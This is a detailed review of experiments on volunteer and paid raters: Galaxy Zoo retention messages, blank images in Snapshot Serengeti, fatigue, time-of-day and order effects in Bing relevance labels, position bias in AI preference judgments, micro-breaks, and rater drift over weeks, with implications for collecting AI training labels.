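They first built a model to predict departures, using a million classifications by 13,475 volunteers. During a session, it estimated the probability that the volunteer would stop within five minutes. It used 16 facts about the person's activity, such as the average length of their sessions and how many seconds they were taking per galaxy. Two thirds of the volunteers had only had one session, so there was often little data for the model to use.

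When the estimate passed 50%, the system could show one of three messages:

- **Helpfulness:** please don't stop yet, because your votes are helping us to understand galaxies.
- **Community:** thousands of people take part, and you can discuss the images with them on the forum.
- **Reassurance:** we use statistics to get the most from every answer, so you needn't worry about being right.

The trial ran for six weeks in August and September 2015 with 3,377 volunteers, three quarters of them new. The researchers randomly assigned them to seven groups. They tested each of three messages on two groups, showing it to one group when the model predicted they were about to leave and to the other at a random time. The seventh group saw no messages. Volunteers got at most one message per session and could opt out of further ones. The group sizes in the paper add up to 3,967 rather than 3,377, with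 no explanation.

The researchers left out 33 very heavy contributors at the request of Galaxy Zoo's administrators. These volunteers averaged 456 galaxies per session, while everyone else averaged fewer than 50. Leaving them out stops a few people from distorting the averages, but the results then don't apply to the volunteers such projects depend on most.

Volunteers who saw the helpfulness message at the predicted time classified 19.6% more galaxies than those who saw it at a random time. The paper gives no percentage for how the predicted-time group compared with volunteers who saw no message. None of the three random-time groups differed significantly from the control group. The community and reassurance messages had no clear effect even at the predicted time. The researchers suspect that the community message, which linked to the forum, drew people away from the task.

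A second trial, with 1,290 volunteers, varied how high the predicted probability of a volunteer leaving had to be before the helpfulness message appeared. A threshold of 50% produced more classifications than 30% or 70%. At 30%, the system interrupts many people who would have carried on, and at 70% it misses many who are about to leave.

The messages were meant to keep volunteers on the site longer, but in the first trial no group spent more time there than the control group, which averaged about 14.5 minutes. The successful group worked faster instead, taking 26 seconds per galaxy after the message, against 33.5 in the control group. The faster pace makes the check on quality especially important.

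Galaxy Zoo has no answer key, so Segal and colleagues compared each group's votes with the votes that earlier volunteers had given on the same galaxies. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all possible answers

Here p is an answer's share of the group's votes and q is its share of the earlier votes. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and increases as they differ more. The researchers averaged it over all galaxies and found no significant difference between groups, but didn't report the scores.

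This measure can miss careless work. Suppose 80% of earlier volunteers called a galaxy smooth and 20% saw spiral arms, and only one member of the group has looked at it. If that person always clicks the most common answer, the divergence is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. A careful person, who answers "smooth" 80% of the time as earlier volunteers did, gets 0.22 on those occasions and 1.61 on the others. That averages 0.50, so the careless person looks better. The problem shrinks as more members of the group classify each galaxy, but the paper doesn't give the number per galaxy. The trial found no sign of worse labels, but it could have missed a moderate decline.

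### Weighing a message against the interruption

A message can also disturb someone who is working happily. And if the system may show only one message per session, using it now rules out a better moment later. Segal, Gal and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Interventions via Offline Policy Evaluation*, treated this as a choice to make again after every galaxy:

V(s) = the larger of B(s) and the average V of the states that may follow if the system waits

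The state s describes the volunteer's session so far, including its length, their speed and their predicted chance of leaving. B(s) is the number of further classifications expected after the best available message, with later ones counting slightly less. B(s) needs no separate penalty for interruptions, because if a message tends to drive people away in some state, past volunteers who saw it there will have made few classifications afterwards, and B(s) will be low. The researchers estimated these values from about 5,300 volunteers who had seen messages at random times.

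They tested the method in 2017 on 3,383 volunteers and reported 69% more contributions than under the 2016 rule, which showed the helpfulness message whenever someone seemed about to leave. That figure isn't a fair estimate of the effect, because it leaves out everyone who received no message and, in the new method's group only, everyone who never got the community or reassurance message. The method chose those messages for particular kinds of people. For example, it gave the reassurance message to first-time visitors who were productive, worked slowly and seemed unlikely to leave. Such people would probably have done more than average without any message. A fair comparison would include everyone in each group, whatever they saw. The paper doesn't report that comparison or label quality.

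### Removing the dull items

Projects can also change the work itself, for example by removing photographs with no animals in them to save volunteers' time. Around 70% of the photographs in Snapshot Serengeti are blanks of this kind, often because waving grass has set off the camera. Zooniverse's *No animals present* (2016) reports that staff noticed people who saw fewer blanks also did less work.

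The suspicion came from an experiment described in MICO's *Snapshot Serengeti an unexpected discovery*, a post from a research project that worked with Zooniverse. Researchers tried to please volunteers by mixing 20 photographs of their favourite animals with 30 random ones. Volunteers who saw this mix classified fewer images than those who saw 50 random ones. Adding the favourites had reduced the expected share of blank images from about 70% to 42%.

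In July 2015, Zooniverse's Alex Bowyer tested how blank images affect the length of volunteers' sessions. MICO's *Blank and non-blank images in Snapshot Serengeti* reports that 1,882 people took part, each randomly assigned to a set of 70 images with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% blanks, or to the project's usual mix. Average session length rose with the share of blanks. Sessions with no blanks were clearly shorter than those with 80% blanks or the usual mix, but the groups with 40% or more didn't differ significantly from one another. Bowyer compares the effect to a slot machine, where rare and unpredictable rewards keep people playing.

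The direction of the result is plausible, but the analysis used only 1,506 of 4,204 sessions. It excluded sessions that included ordinary images, which the site showed when the server was slow or when a volunteer had finished the 70. This could have removed many of the longest sessions. Longer sessions may also yield less useful work. At 80% blanks, a volunteer has to look at five times as many photographs to see as many animals as someone shown no blanks. The post doesn't report how many animals volunteers labelled or how accurately they labelled them, so it doesn't show whether a project should keep its blanks.

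AI developers who let models handle easy comparisons and send only the hard ones to people face a similar choice. The nearest test is a 2019 trial on Galaxy Zoo, which Gal, Segal and colleagues (2022) describe in *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science*. A neural network classified every galaxy and prioritised the ones it was unsure about when assigning work to volunteers. Volunteers could choose this version or the old one, which ignored difficulty. The trial randomly assigned those who chose the new version to see one of four messages about working with the machine, or no message.

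| Group | Average classifications | Average sessions |
|---|---|---|
| New version, "We need you to classify the hard ones!" | 46.4 | 4.1 |
| New version, no message | 36.0 | 3.1 |
| Old version | 19.5 | 1.5 |

Only the first two rows form a randomised comparison. The message raised contributions by 29% because people came back more often; they did no more per session. This is better evidence of retention than the 2015 message trial gave. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers dropped 456 people who opted out of messages, and people in the no-message group had nothing to opt out of. If those 456 were spread evenly over the four message groups and had classified nothing, the average would fall from 46.4 to 40 or 41. That is still above the no-message group's 36, but the difference may no longer be statistically significant.

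The third row mostly reflects who chose the old version. When Gal and colleagues matched volunteers with similar behaviour, the gap in sessions between the old version and the new one without a message was no longer significant. But they used behaviour recorded after volunteers had chosen a version, and the version could have affected that behaviour. So it is still unclear whether harder galaxies encourage or discourage volunteers.

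Volunteers may also react differently now. Zooniverse says about a third of its projects use machine learning, and Drahl reports in *Relaying Public Input on Machine Learning to Researchers* that staff noticed a wave of uncertainty and discomfort about it from late 2023. Telling volunteers that they were helping a machine seemed flattering in 2019, but the same message might now remind them that the machine could replace them.

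### Novelty notices and recruitment emails

Some volunteers enjoy seeing something nobody has seen before. Jackson, Crowston and colleagues tested a notice in Higgs Hunters, a particle physics project, that told volunteers when they were the first to view an image (*Guess what! You're the First to See this Event*, 2016). New volunteers who saw the notice contributed more.

*Motivating Participation through Novelty Cues* (Jackson, 2019) tested notices that told volunteers when an image was new. The study covered three projects, but only Gravity Spy, where volunteers sort noise in gravitational-wave data, assigned people at random. People who classify many images are more likely to come across a new one, so simply comparing those who saw a notice with those who didn't would exaggerate its effect. Jackson tried to correct for this by identifying people in the control group who would have seen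 a notice. In the other two projects, everyone could see notices while new images lasted, and Jackson compared those weeks with other weeks. The notices increased motivation in most circumstances, though the effect seemed to depend on the project's design and on individual taste.

A project can also honestly show such a notice only to the first person who sees each image. If it wants ten votes on each image, at most one classification in ten can carry the notice. Raters of newly generated AI answers are nearly always the first to read them, so the notice would be true of nearly every answer and would probably soon lose its appeal.

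In a much larger trial, *Recruiting Messages Matter*, Lee, Crowston and colleagues (2017) tested how to recruit people by sending 36,513 registered Zooniverse users one of four emails about Gravity Spy. 5.80% of recipients clicked in the email offering a chance to learn, compared with 4.70% for the one about astrophysicists needing help. Click rates for the emails about contributing to science and joining fellow volunteers fell in between.

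According to a fuller report on the same trial, *Appealing to different motivations in a message to recruit citizen scientists* (2018), people who clicked on the request for help were the most likely to classify anything, even though a developer who judged the emails by clicks would have dropped that one. Only 808 recipients across all four groups classified anything, and the median person had one session. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many volunteers returned or how much each one did, but the samples were too small to rule out sizeable differences.

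### More contributions can mean worse labels

None of the Galaxy Zoo trials checked labels against experts' answers. Their main outcome was the number of classifications, and the value of extra classifications depends on how accurate they are.

In the earlier example, five volunteers are each right 70% of the time and their majority is right 84% of the time. If a message produces two more votes that are as good as the first five, the majority of seven is right 87% of the time. If the two new votes are guesses, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the labels get worse despite the extra votes. In this example, the extra votes improve the result only if each is right more than about 60% of the time.

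The extra votes from a well-timed message come from people who were about to stop. Reassurance could add good labels if they were stopping because they worried about mistakes, but if they were tired, the message adds poor ones. The model that predicts departures can't distinguish these cases from activity records alone.

This matters more in paid rating, where a vendor can already get more labels by buying more hours. A vendor that copied the helpfulness message would need to place gold items right after it and compare accuracy on them with accuracy at the same point in sessions without a message. An average over the whole session could hide a decline in the last few minutes.

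### What the volunteers knew

When the Galaxy Zoo message trial began in 2015, the project told volunteers that it was testing a new messaging system and that they could opt out of further messages. The project later acknowledged in its debrief that it had also been testing how the messages' content and timing affected participation. It had not told volunteers this at the start because doing so would have affected the results.

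The project told volunteers about the findings in July 2018, about two years after the first paper. One volunteer commented on Galaxy Zoo's results post to ask why it had taken so long, given that "we are the 'lab rats' here". That month, Zooniverse (2018) announced that volunteers in future studies involving its Oxford team would get a debrief after data collection and could withdraw their data before analysis.

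There is a reasonable case for the original secrecy, because the messages were mild and people who know that a message is meant to stop them leaving may respond differently. But the messages were meant to change a decision at the moment someone made it, and being able to stop them is a poor substitute for knowing their purpose. The 2019 trial, Galaxy Zoo's *Machine Learning Messaging Experiment*, suggests that so much secrecy may be unnecessary. Galaxy Zoo told volunteers beforehand that researchers were studying how to communicate with them, and the trial still found a difference between one message and none.

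Segal and colleagues warn about using such methods for financial or political gain. Paid rating is a commercial use, and raters depend on the sender of the messages for income. A volunteer can close a message like "Please don't stop just yet" and stop working, but a contractor who gets it from the company that assigns the work may not feel free to ignore it.

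## Labelling records within a working session: fatigue, time of day and order

Volunteers seldom work into a third or fourth hour, so their records contain little evidence about long shifts. Microsoft has better evidence because it routinely pays outside raters to judge Bing search results. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, examined these labels for effects of fatigue, time of day and order.

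In the main task, a rater saw a search query and a web page and rated the page bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The raters had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors regularly compared their scores with those of other raters and of specialists. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. They resemble contracted AI raters more than volunteers do, and Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people who have less training and are paid by the item.

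### Comparing raters with themselves

Some raters are much more generous than others. Even after allowing for session length, the Bing raters' typical scores ranged from 7 to 79, with the middle half of raters spanning 13 points.

Suppose Ana usually gives pages 60 points and Ben gives them 40. If Ana works at noon and Ben at 3 a.m., a chart of average scores by hour will show a 20-point drop overnight, although neither of them has changed. To avoid this mistake, the researchers used a mixed-effects model. For time in a session, it looks roughly like this:

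score = overall average + rater's usual difference from it + slope × hours worked + unexplained remainder

The model estimates each rater's usual level and the slope together, so the slope depends mainly on whether Ana and Ben each score pages higher in their third hour than in their first. The two aren't perfectly separated, because the model has too little data to estimate the usual level well for anyone who gave only a few labels.

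This version also gives every rater the same slope. A slope of 1 point per hour could mean that every rater rose by 1 point an hour, or that one in ten rose by 10 points and the rest didn't change.

### Scores rise during a session

Thomas and colleagues defined a session as a run of labels with no break longer than an hour. Within sessions, scores rose by 1.09 points per hour on average. In a second model, which counted labels instead of hours, scores rose by 0.013 points per label. Consecutive scores also became more alike, and each label took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before.

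If the rise is linear, a page at the end of a four-hour session gets about 4.4 points more than it would have got at the start. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by at most a few points. If raters judge the old version's pages in the first hour and the new version's in the fourth, the new version scores about 3.3 points higher without being any better. If the software mixes the two versions' pages throughout the session, both gain about 2.2 points on average, so the comparison stays fair.

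The straight line is only an approximation. Together, the two slopes imply about 84 labels an hour, or 43 seconds each. Saving 0.16 seconds with each label would bring the time per label to zero after about 270 labels, so the speeding up must level off before then. The rise in scores may level off too.

Practice also makes people faster, so speed alone doesn't prove that the raters were trying less. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports that people labelling social influence in texts sped up over the project while agreement among the experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405 on a chance-corrected scale. But a rater who is improving should still give bad pages low scores, whereas the Bing raters drifted towards good scores whatever the page, and their scores varied less. This fits with less checking, because the guidelines asked them to look for several qualities beyond whether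 the page was on topic, and a tired rater can save effort by assuming that a page is adequate. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found a related pattern in sentiment labels, with two of the three raters giving longer runs of identical labels in later batches.

Less effort is the better explanation, but Thomas and colleagues didn't report accuracy on gold items by hour of the session, which would have been the most direct test. They acknowledge that their interface may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click, which could distort the size of the effect. Raters stopping early on bad days could also distort it, because a larger share of third and fourth hours would then come from good days. Comparing raters with themselves doesn't remove that difference.

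The overnight results are the hardest to explain by fatigue alone. During the day, scores rose as people worked longer, most steeply around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., but from about 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. they fell. If tired raters merely assumed that pages were adequate, scores should have risen at night too. The researchers suggest that fatigue is mixed with some other effect of the time of day. The figure of 1.09 therefore averages positive and negative slopes, and subtracting it from every score would make the overnight labels less accurate.

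### The hour, the day and one overnight drop

Time of day affected scores more than an hour of work did. Mean scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall average to 2.71 points above it, depending on the rater's local time. They were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and highest in the morning and early afternoon. Each hour of the day had around 10,000 scores from more than 100 raters, and the differences remained in a mixed-effects model.

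Thomas and colleagues point out that this could easily spoil a comparison. If raters judge one version of the search engine before dawn and the other at lunchtime, the second gains several points from the timing alone. Mood is one possible cause, since earlier studies found that it changes over the day. But the study didn't assign raters their hours. Someone labelling at 3 a.m. may have just finished another job, and the effect of the hour can't be separated in the records from the effect of whatever the rater did beforehand.

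The day of the week mattered less, and average scores ranged from 1.02 points below the norm to 1.22 points above it. The pattern varied by country. American raters gave much higher scores at weekends, while Spanish raters gave very low ones on Mondays.

A rater's labelling can change from one day to the next without changing during either day. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked which uses of a rhetorical construction in research papers they found annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so a check for fatigue within sessions would have missed the change.

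In April 2021, a daily score for one component of Microsoft's Bing search engine fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. Microsoft calculated the score from tens of thousands of labels, and it normally moved by about 0.1 points from day to day. The team had not changed the labelling system or the workload, and knew of no change to the ranking algorithm that could explain such a large fall. They traced the drop to labels from a few days, especially those from raters in a small number of countries. When they collected new labels, the score returned to normal.

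The score fell after a major religious festival had begun, and the largest changes were mostly in countries where many people observe it. Fasting, ceremonies and disrupted sleep could all have affected the raters, or different people may have been working while the usual raters were on holiday. Nobody interviewed the raters, and Thomas and colleagues say they will never know the cause. The relabelling makes it likely that the drop came from the labels and not from the search engine. Tens of thousands of independent errors would almost have cancelled out, which means that many raters must have shifted in the same direction at once.

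### The influence of earlier items

A rater's judgment of one item can also depend on the items before it. Thomas and colleagues studied this in more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 raters. When the first label of a session was "perfect", later "perfect" labels were 47% more common than usual. When it was "bad", later "bad" labels were 9% more common and "perfect" labels 14% less common. Every first label except "fair" made the same label more common later in the session.

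The second label was the most likely to match the first, the third was somewhat less likely to, and the match rate fell to chance some time after the tenth. Generosity could explain those percentages, because a generous rater gives high scores throughout a session, but it would also keep the match rate above chance all session. Psychologists call this kind of pull from the first label anchoring, in which an early judgment becomes a reference point for later ones.

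However, the first label may not be special. If each label pulls the next slightly towards it, the second label will resemble the first most and the resemblance will fade after that, so the chart would look much the same. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of search labels in which calling one document relevant raised by 22% the chance that the next would get the same label.

Earlier items can also push judgments the other way. In another experiment that the Bing researchers cite, people who began with twenty high-quality documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than people who had begun with poor ones. Similarly, a rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) said that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed more objective than they otherwise would have. However, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found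 that people who checked labels suggested by AI didn't form a strong and lasting impression of the AI's accuracy from the first few, although each person checked only ten.

Because the direction of the effect differs between tasks, a developer can't apply the same correction to all of them. Shuffling the items separately for each rater is safer, because then no item always follows an especially good or bad one.

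Bing's raters also scored pages higher as they became familiar with a website. Each further page a rater saw from the same site scored about 0.5 points higher, so the fifth scored about 2 points higher than the first. People who rate AI answers might similarly come to favour a model's style after reading its answers for weeks, but this is only a guess from the search data.

### Left, right, first and second

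Preference labels may also depend on which answer is on the left or comes first. Thomas and colleagues tested this by showing 1,000 untrained people two pages of search results that differed only in background colour. One background was white and the other was a neon green that made the text hard to read. The share of people who preferred the green page was 32% when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right.

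Experienced raters were much less susceptible to position bias. Across about 5,000 pairs of results pages and more than 50,000 labels, the page on the left gained only about 2%. Even a bias that small matters when two systems are nearly equal.

The evidence from AI preference data is inconsistent:

- Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. But stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The raters had also given the second answer a higher helpfulness score more often when they scored the answers individually.
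- In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the positions were random, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. The three AI judges in the same comparison favoured it, one of them in more than 60% of cases.
- de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, also found no preference for either position. They had only about 3,000 choices, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one among experienced Bing raters.

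With more than two options, the bias can go either way. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering four-option questions in random order chose the first option 20.9% of the time, compared with 25% for an even spread. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that older answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were up to 30% more likely to be chosen when the site listed them first than when it shuffled the order.

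Randomising the positions turns this bias into noise that favours neither answer, without removing it. Suppose raters choose the correct answer, A, 70% of the time when they read properly, but click the left answer without reading in 10% of comparisons. If A is on the left half the time, it wins 68% of comparisons. If A is always on the left, it wins 73%, and if it is always on the right, it wins 63%. A developer who always puts the new model on the same side will therefore overestimate or underestimate its improvement, and collecting more labels won't correct the error.

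None of these studies measured whether the bias grows as raters tire. Thomas and colleagues suspect that order effects may be stronger late in a session, but their data came from too many separate experiments for a thorough test.

### Raters who switch tasks

Bing's raters could also do many other kinds of work on the same platform, such as transcription or image labelling. Thomas and colleagues examined more than 300 million items of work by over 100,000 people. The average rater worked on 2.14 kinds of task a day, and more than half switched at least once within any twelve minutes of work.

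Accuracy on gold items was 0.3% lower for each additional kind of task a rater did in a day, so someone who did ten kinds would be about 2.7% less accurate than someone who did one. The cause is unclear. Switching may distract people, or they may make mistakes while learning a new task. Inattentive people may also switch more, and the platform forces raters to switch when it blocks them for low accuracy.

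This doesn't show that variety is harmful, because the raters chose when to switch. A schedule that moved them to another familiar task every two hours could have quite a different effect. Only a trial that randomly assigned raters to schedules could separate these explanations.

### Sudden and gradual declines in accuracy

Photographs of aeroplanes and frogs have indisputable correct labels, unlike search results. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 tiny images into ten categories, and the records keep the order of their answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses those records to plot accuracy curves for individual workers.

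The workers were right 94.9% of the time on average, and only 18 were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on their second hundred images than on their first. If everyone had the same steady accuracy, chance alone would produce one or two such drops, so most of the 18 probably did get worse. Harder photographs don't explain the drops, because other workers stayed accurate on the same images. Mou and colleagues don't report how many people improved by more than 10 points, so it is hard to judge how unusual the declines were.

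The paper describes three workers' accuracy curves in detail. One worker's accuracy was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then collapsed. Another's dropped to about 15% between the 100th and 120th images, then recovered. The third worker improved at first, stayed close to perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered.

The dataset included ten attention checks per person, and half of the 18 workers passed enough to meet its standard. The worker with the temporary lapse passed nine. A developer who used only an overall pass mark would have kept every label from those who met the standard, including the bad stretches. The average across all workers would also hide the problem, since these 18 are only 0.7% of the total.

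Professionals also get worse during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, in which the share of healthy scans they correctly identified fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The radiologists raised more false alarms, whereas the Bing raters became more lenient. Raters may err in whichever direction feels safer.

A second radiology study compared trainees' drafts of 117,402 reports with the versions that senior colleagues had reviewed. The drafts matched the final versions less closely as the day went on. The match partly recovered around midday, but less so towards the end of the week. Similarity between reports isn't the same as diagnostic accuracy, but the midday recovery suggests fatigue rather than a lasting change in standards, which a lunch break would not reverse.

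The vigilance decrement is psychologists' term for a decline in people's ability to detect things during long monitoring tasks. It is especially relevant to AI raters looking for rare failures. Suppose 2% of answers contain a dangerous medical error. A rater who stops looking and marks every answer safe is still right 98% of the time. Ordinary accuracy figures will hardly change, so the gold items have to include enough dangerous answers to reveal the decline.

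### Few measurements of tired preference raters

Few published studies measure fatigue in preference labelling, even from 2025 and 2026. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) is unusual in giving hourly figures. Fifteen professional raters worked in three groups of five. Quality fell by 0.08 per hour in the group that only chose the better answer, 0.06 in the group that used a five-point scale, and 0.03 in the group that used sliders to record support, opposition and hesitation.

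These figures are weak evidence, because Du doesn't define quality. If 0.08 means eight percentage points of accuracy, a rater who starts at 90% would fall to 58% after four hours, not far above guessing. That seems implausible for trained professionals. With five people per group, one or two unusual raters could also explain the difference between the formats.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters made 420 judgments between pairs of stories, and the researchers timed each one. The raters' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest rater kept a steady pace, which is mildly reassuring, but a person can spend the same time on every pair and still check less.

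de Langis and colleagues watched the reading itself. They blurred the text so that raters had to move a mouse over the words to read them. People often skipped the ends of answers, particularly those of the answer they rejected. Slower reading didn't mean better labels, since raters who disagreed with each other had spent slightly longer per word than those who agreed. Each of the 300 people compared only ten pairs, too few to show fatigue. But if even fresh raters skip the ends of answers, tired ones may miss more of the errors there.

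One reason Bing's results don't translate directly into preference labels is that a rater who becomes more generous to both answers in a pair may still prefer the same one, since the higher scores would cancel out. A decline in checking would still affect the comparison.

Comparisons of AI answers also take far longer than Bing's labels. Raters for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds for a simple choice between two long answers, which allows about 34 choices in a four-hour session. The Bing slopes predict a change of 4.4 points over that session if fatigue builds up with time, or about 0.4 points if it builds up with the number of items. The slopes can't show which is right, because hours and labels increase together.

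Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to estimate session lengths from the timestamps in preference datasets and look for shifts within sessions. They would count finding none as evidence against their hypothesis that raters' states bias the labels. The test needs data that identify each rater, and gaps in the timestamps are only a rough guide to rest, since a rater may have been working on another vendor's task.

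### Short breaks

Thomas and colleagues suggest that developers could limit how many items a person labels in one session or day. Short breaks would be a milder remedy. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested two kinds on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group of workers occasionally got a comic to read, another got a game in which they could bet part of their earnings at fair odds, and a third got no breaks. The researchers repeated this for three tasks, with 30 people in each group and 270 submissions in total. They adjusted payments so that total pay was equal across groups.

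The main outcome was how much work people did before leaving. If the published model counts finished items, as seems likely, its coefficients translate as follows:

| Task | Average items without breaks | With comics | With the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5.4 | 4.6 times as many | 3.0 times as many |
| Merging database entries | 12.7 | 2.8 times as many | 1.3 times as many (may be chance) |
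| Identifying images | 47.6 | 1.5 times as many (may be chance) | 0.5 times as many |

Breaks helped most on the task that required careful reading, the closest of the three to comparing AI answers. On the quick image task, the game seems to have driven people away. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suspect it distracted them from work that needed little effort. But the image result is only just statistically significant, and with six comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

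Accuracy on gold items was slightly higher with breaks, but the difference was not significant, and groups of 30 are too small to rule out a useful improvement. The trial is also better evidence about boredom than about long shifts, because workers could leave whenever they liked and many probably left before they were tired. Keeping raters at the task longer has little value for a vendor whose raters already work fixed hours. If breaks lengthen sessions without restoring attention, they could even increase the share of labels from tired people.

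The same four researchers later developed the idea into "micro-diversions" (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015, *And Now for Something Completely Different*). In a bachelor's thesis, *Conversation Workflows with Micro-breaks in Conversational Crowdsourcing*, van der Veeken (2021) offered workers breaks through a chat interface. Quality and engagement rose slightly when the system offered breaks, although nobody took one, so rest can't explain the improvement.

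## Repeated measurements over weeks and months: rater drift

Rest may restore a tired rater's attention, but it won't reverse a change in that rater's standards. Finding such a change requires measuring the same people again weeks or months later. Exam boards have done this for decades, and a few labelling projects have too. Their results are hard to compare because researchers use the word "drift" for at least four different things.

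A rater can become harsher or more lenient, which shifts all their scores in one direction. A rater can also become less consistent, so their scores vary more around the same average. The meaning of the criteria can change because the developer revises the guidelines or because raters interpret the old ones differently after seeing more cases. The pool of raters can also change as people leave and others replace them.

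A change in the pool can move the average without any change in anyone's judgment. Suppose a pool gives answers 60 points on average, and typical raters making up 40% of it leave. If the newcomers would give the same answers 50 points, the new average is

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56

The average falls by 4 points even though no rater's scoring changed. Turnover can also hide a real change. If the raters who stayed had meanwhile become about 7 points more generous, the average would still be about 60, and a developer who watched only that figure would miss the change.

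Some of these changes damage preference labels more than others. A rater who becomes more lenient towards both answers in a pair by the same amount will still prefer the same one, so changes in severity matter much more when raters score answers one at a time.

| Kind of change | What repeated items would show | Effect on preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| A rater becomes harsher or milder | That person's scores move in one direction | None, if both answers in a pair gain or lose equally |
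| A rater becomes less consistent | Scores move both ways and the average stays put | Win rates move towards 50% |
| The criteria change meaning | Scores change mainly on one type of item | Some verdicts reverse |
| The pool changes | People who stayed score as they did before | Depends on what the newcomers prefer |

### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* describes a project in which agreement between raters fell steeply. Three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then labelled seven batches of about 500 between mid-March and late May. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth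 and fifth. Kappa for the whole project was still 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by the convention the researchers use, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed the decline.

The researchers ruled out tweet length and labeling speed as causes of the drop in agreement. Students agreed almost as much on long tweets as on short ones. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the biggest jump in speed came while agreement was still high. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last students' labels on the same tweet.

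| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers' explanation is that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases similarly, whereas their standards can shift when days of other work separate their labels. They recommend that all raters finish each batch within a set window, such as 48 hours, or label together in online sessions.

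But the students may have worked together. At 10 to 20 seconds per tweet, 901 tweets take between two and a half and five hours, and three people working independently would have had to stay within a minute of one another throughout. The software hid each student's labels from the other two, but they could still talk. The agreement of 0.98 is also a little suspicious. Most disagreements in the project were between negative and neutral, and the researchers describe that boundary as genuinely ambiguous in Setswana political talk. Independent raters would be unlikely to agree almost perfectly on tweets like these.

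The records don't prove that the students conferred. If they did, the 0.98 measures how well they reached a consensus, and shared sessions would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Leaving out those 901 tweets would lower the project's overall kappa to about 0.68.

The effect of the time gap is also hard to separate from other changes that spring. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. The first three batches fell in ordinary teaching weeks, the fifth coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh ran towards the end of the semester. The comparison by time gap pools all the batches, so it partly compares March with May. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would be more informative, although three raters would still be a very small sample.

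The longer runs of identical labels are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. If labels arrive in random order, the expected run length depends only on how common each label is:

average run = 1 / (1 − sum of the squared shares of the labels)

With the project's overall mix of 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral tweets, the expected average run length is 1.6. For a batch with 8% positive, 55% negative and 37% neutral tweets, it would be 1.8, even if the student read every tweet carefully. Run lengths can therefore reveal inattention only after they are adjusted for the mix of labels.

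The same three students labelled every batch, so turnover can't explain the fall in agreement, but any of the other three kinds of drift could. A change in criteria should concentrate the new disagreements on the boundary between two labels, while carelessness should spread them over all the labels. The paper describes both patterns. In one passage, confusion between negative and neutral grows in the later batches, and in another it holds steady. The researchers suggest that future projects re-label a small fixed set of tweets at the start of each batch, which would help settle the question by comparing each rater's labels with their own earlier ones.

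### Crowd workers over nine months

Much larger records show almost no decline in accuracy. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million labels that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers produced over three to nine months. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. For workers who completed at least 100 tasks, the study compared accuracy at the start and end of each person's time on a task.

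| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Each person changed by only about 3 points up or down on average, so the steady averages were not the result of large individual changes cancelling out. Workers who checked answers also became about 25% faster, with no loss of accuracy.

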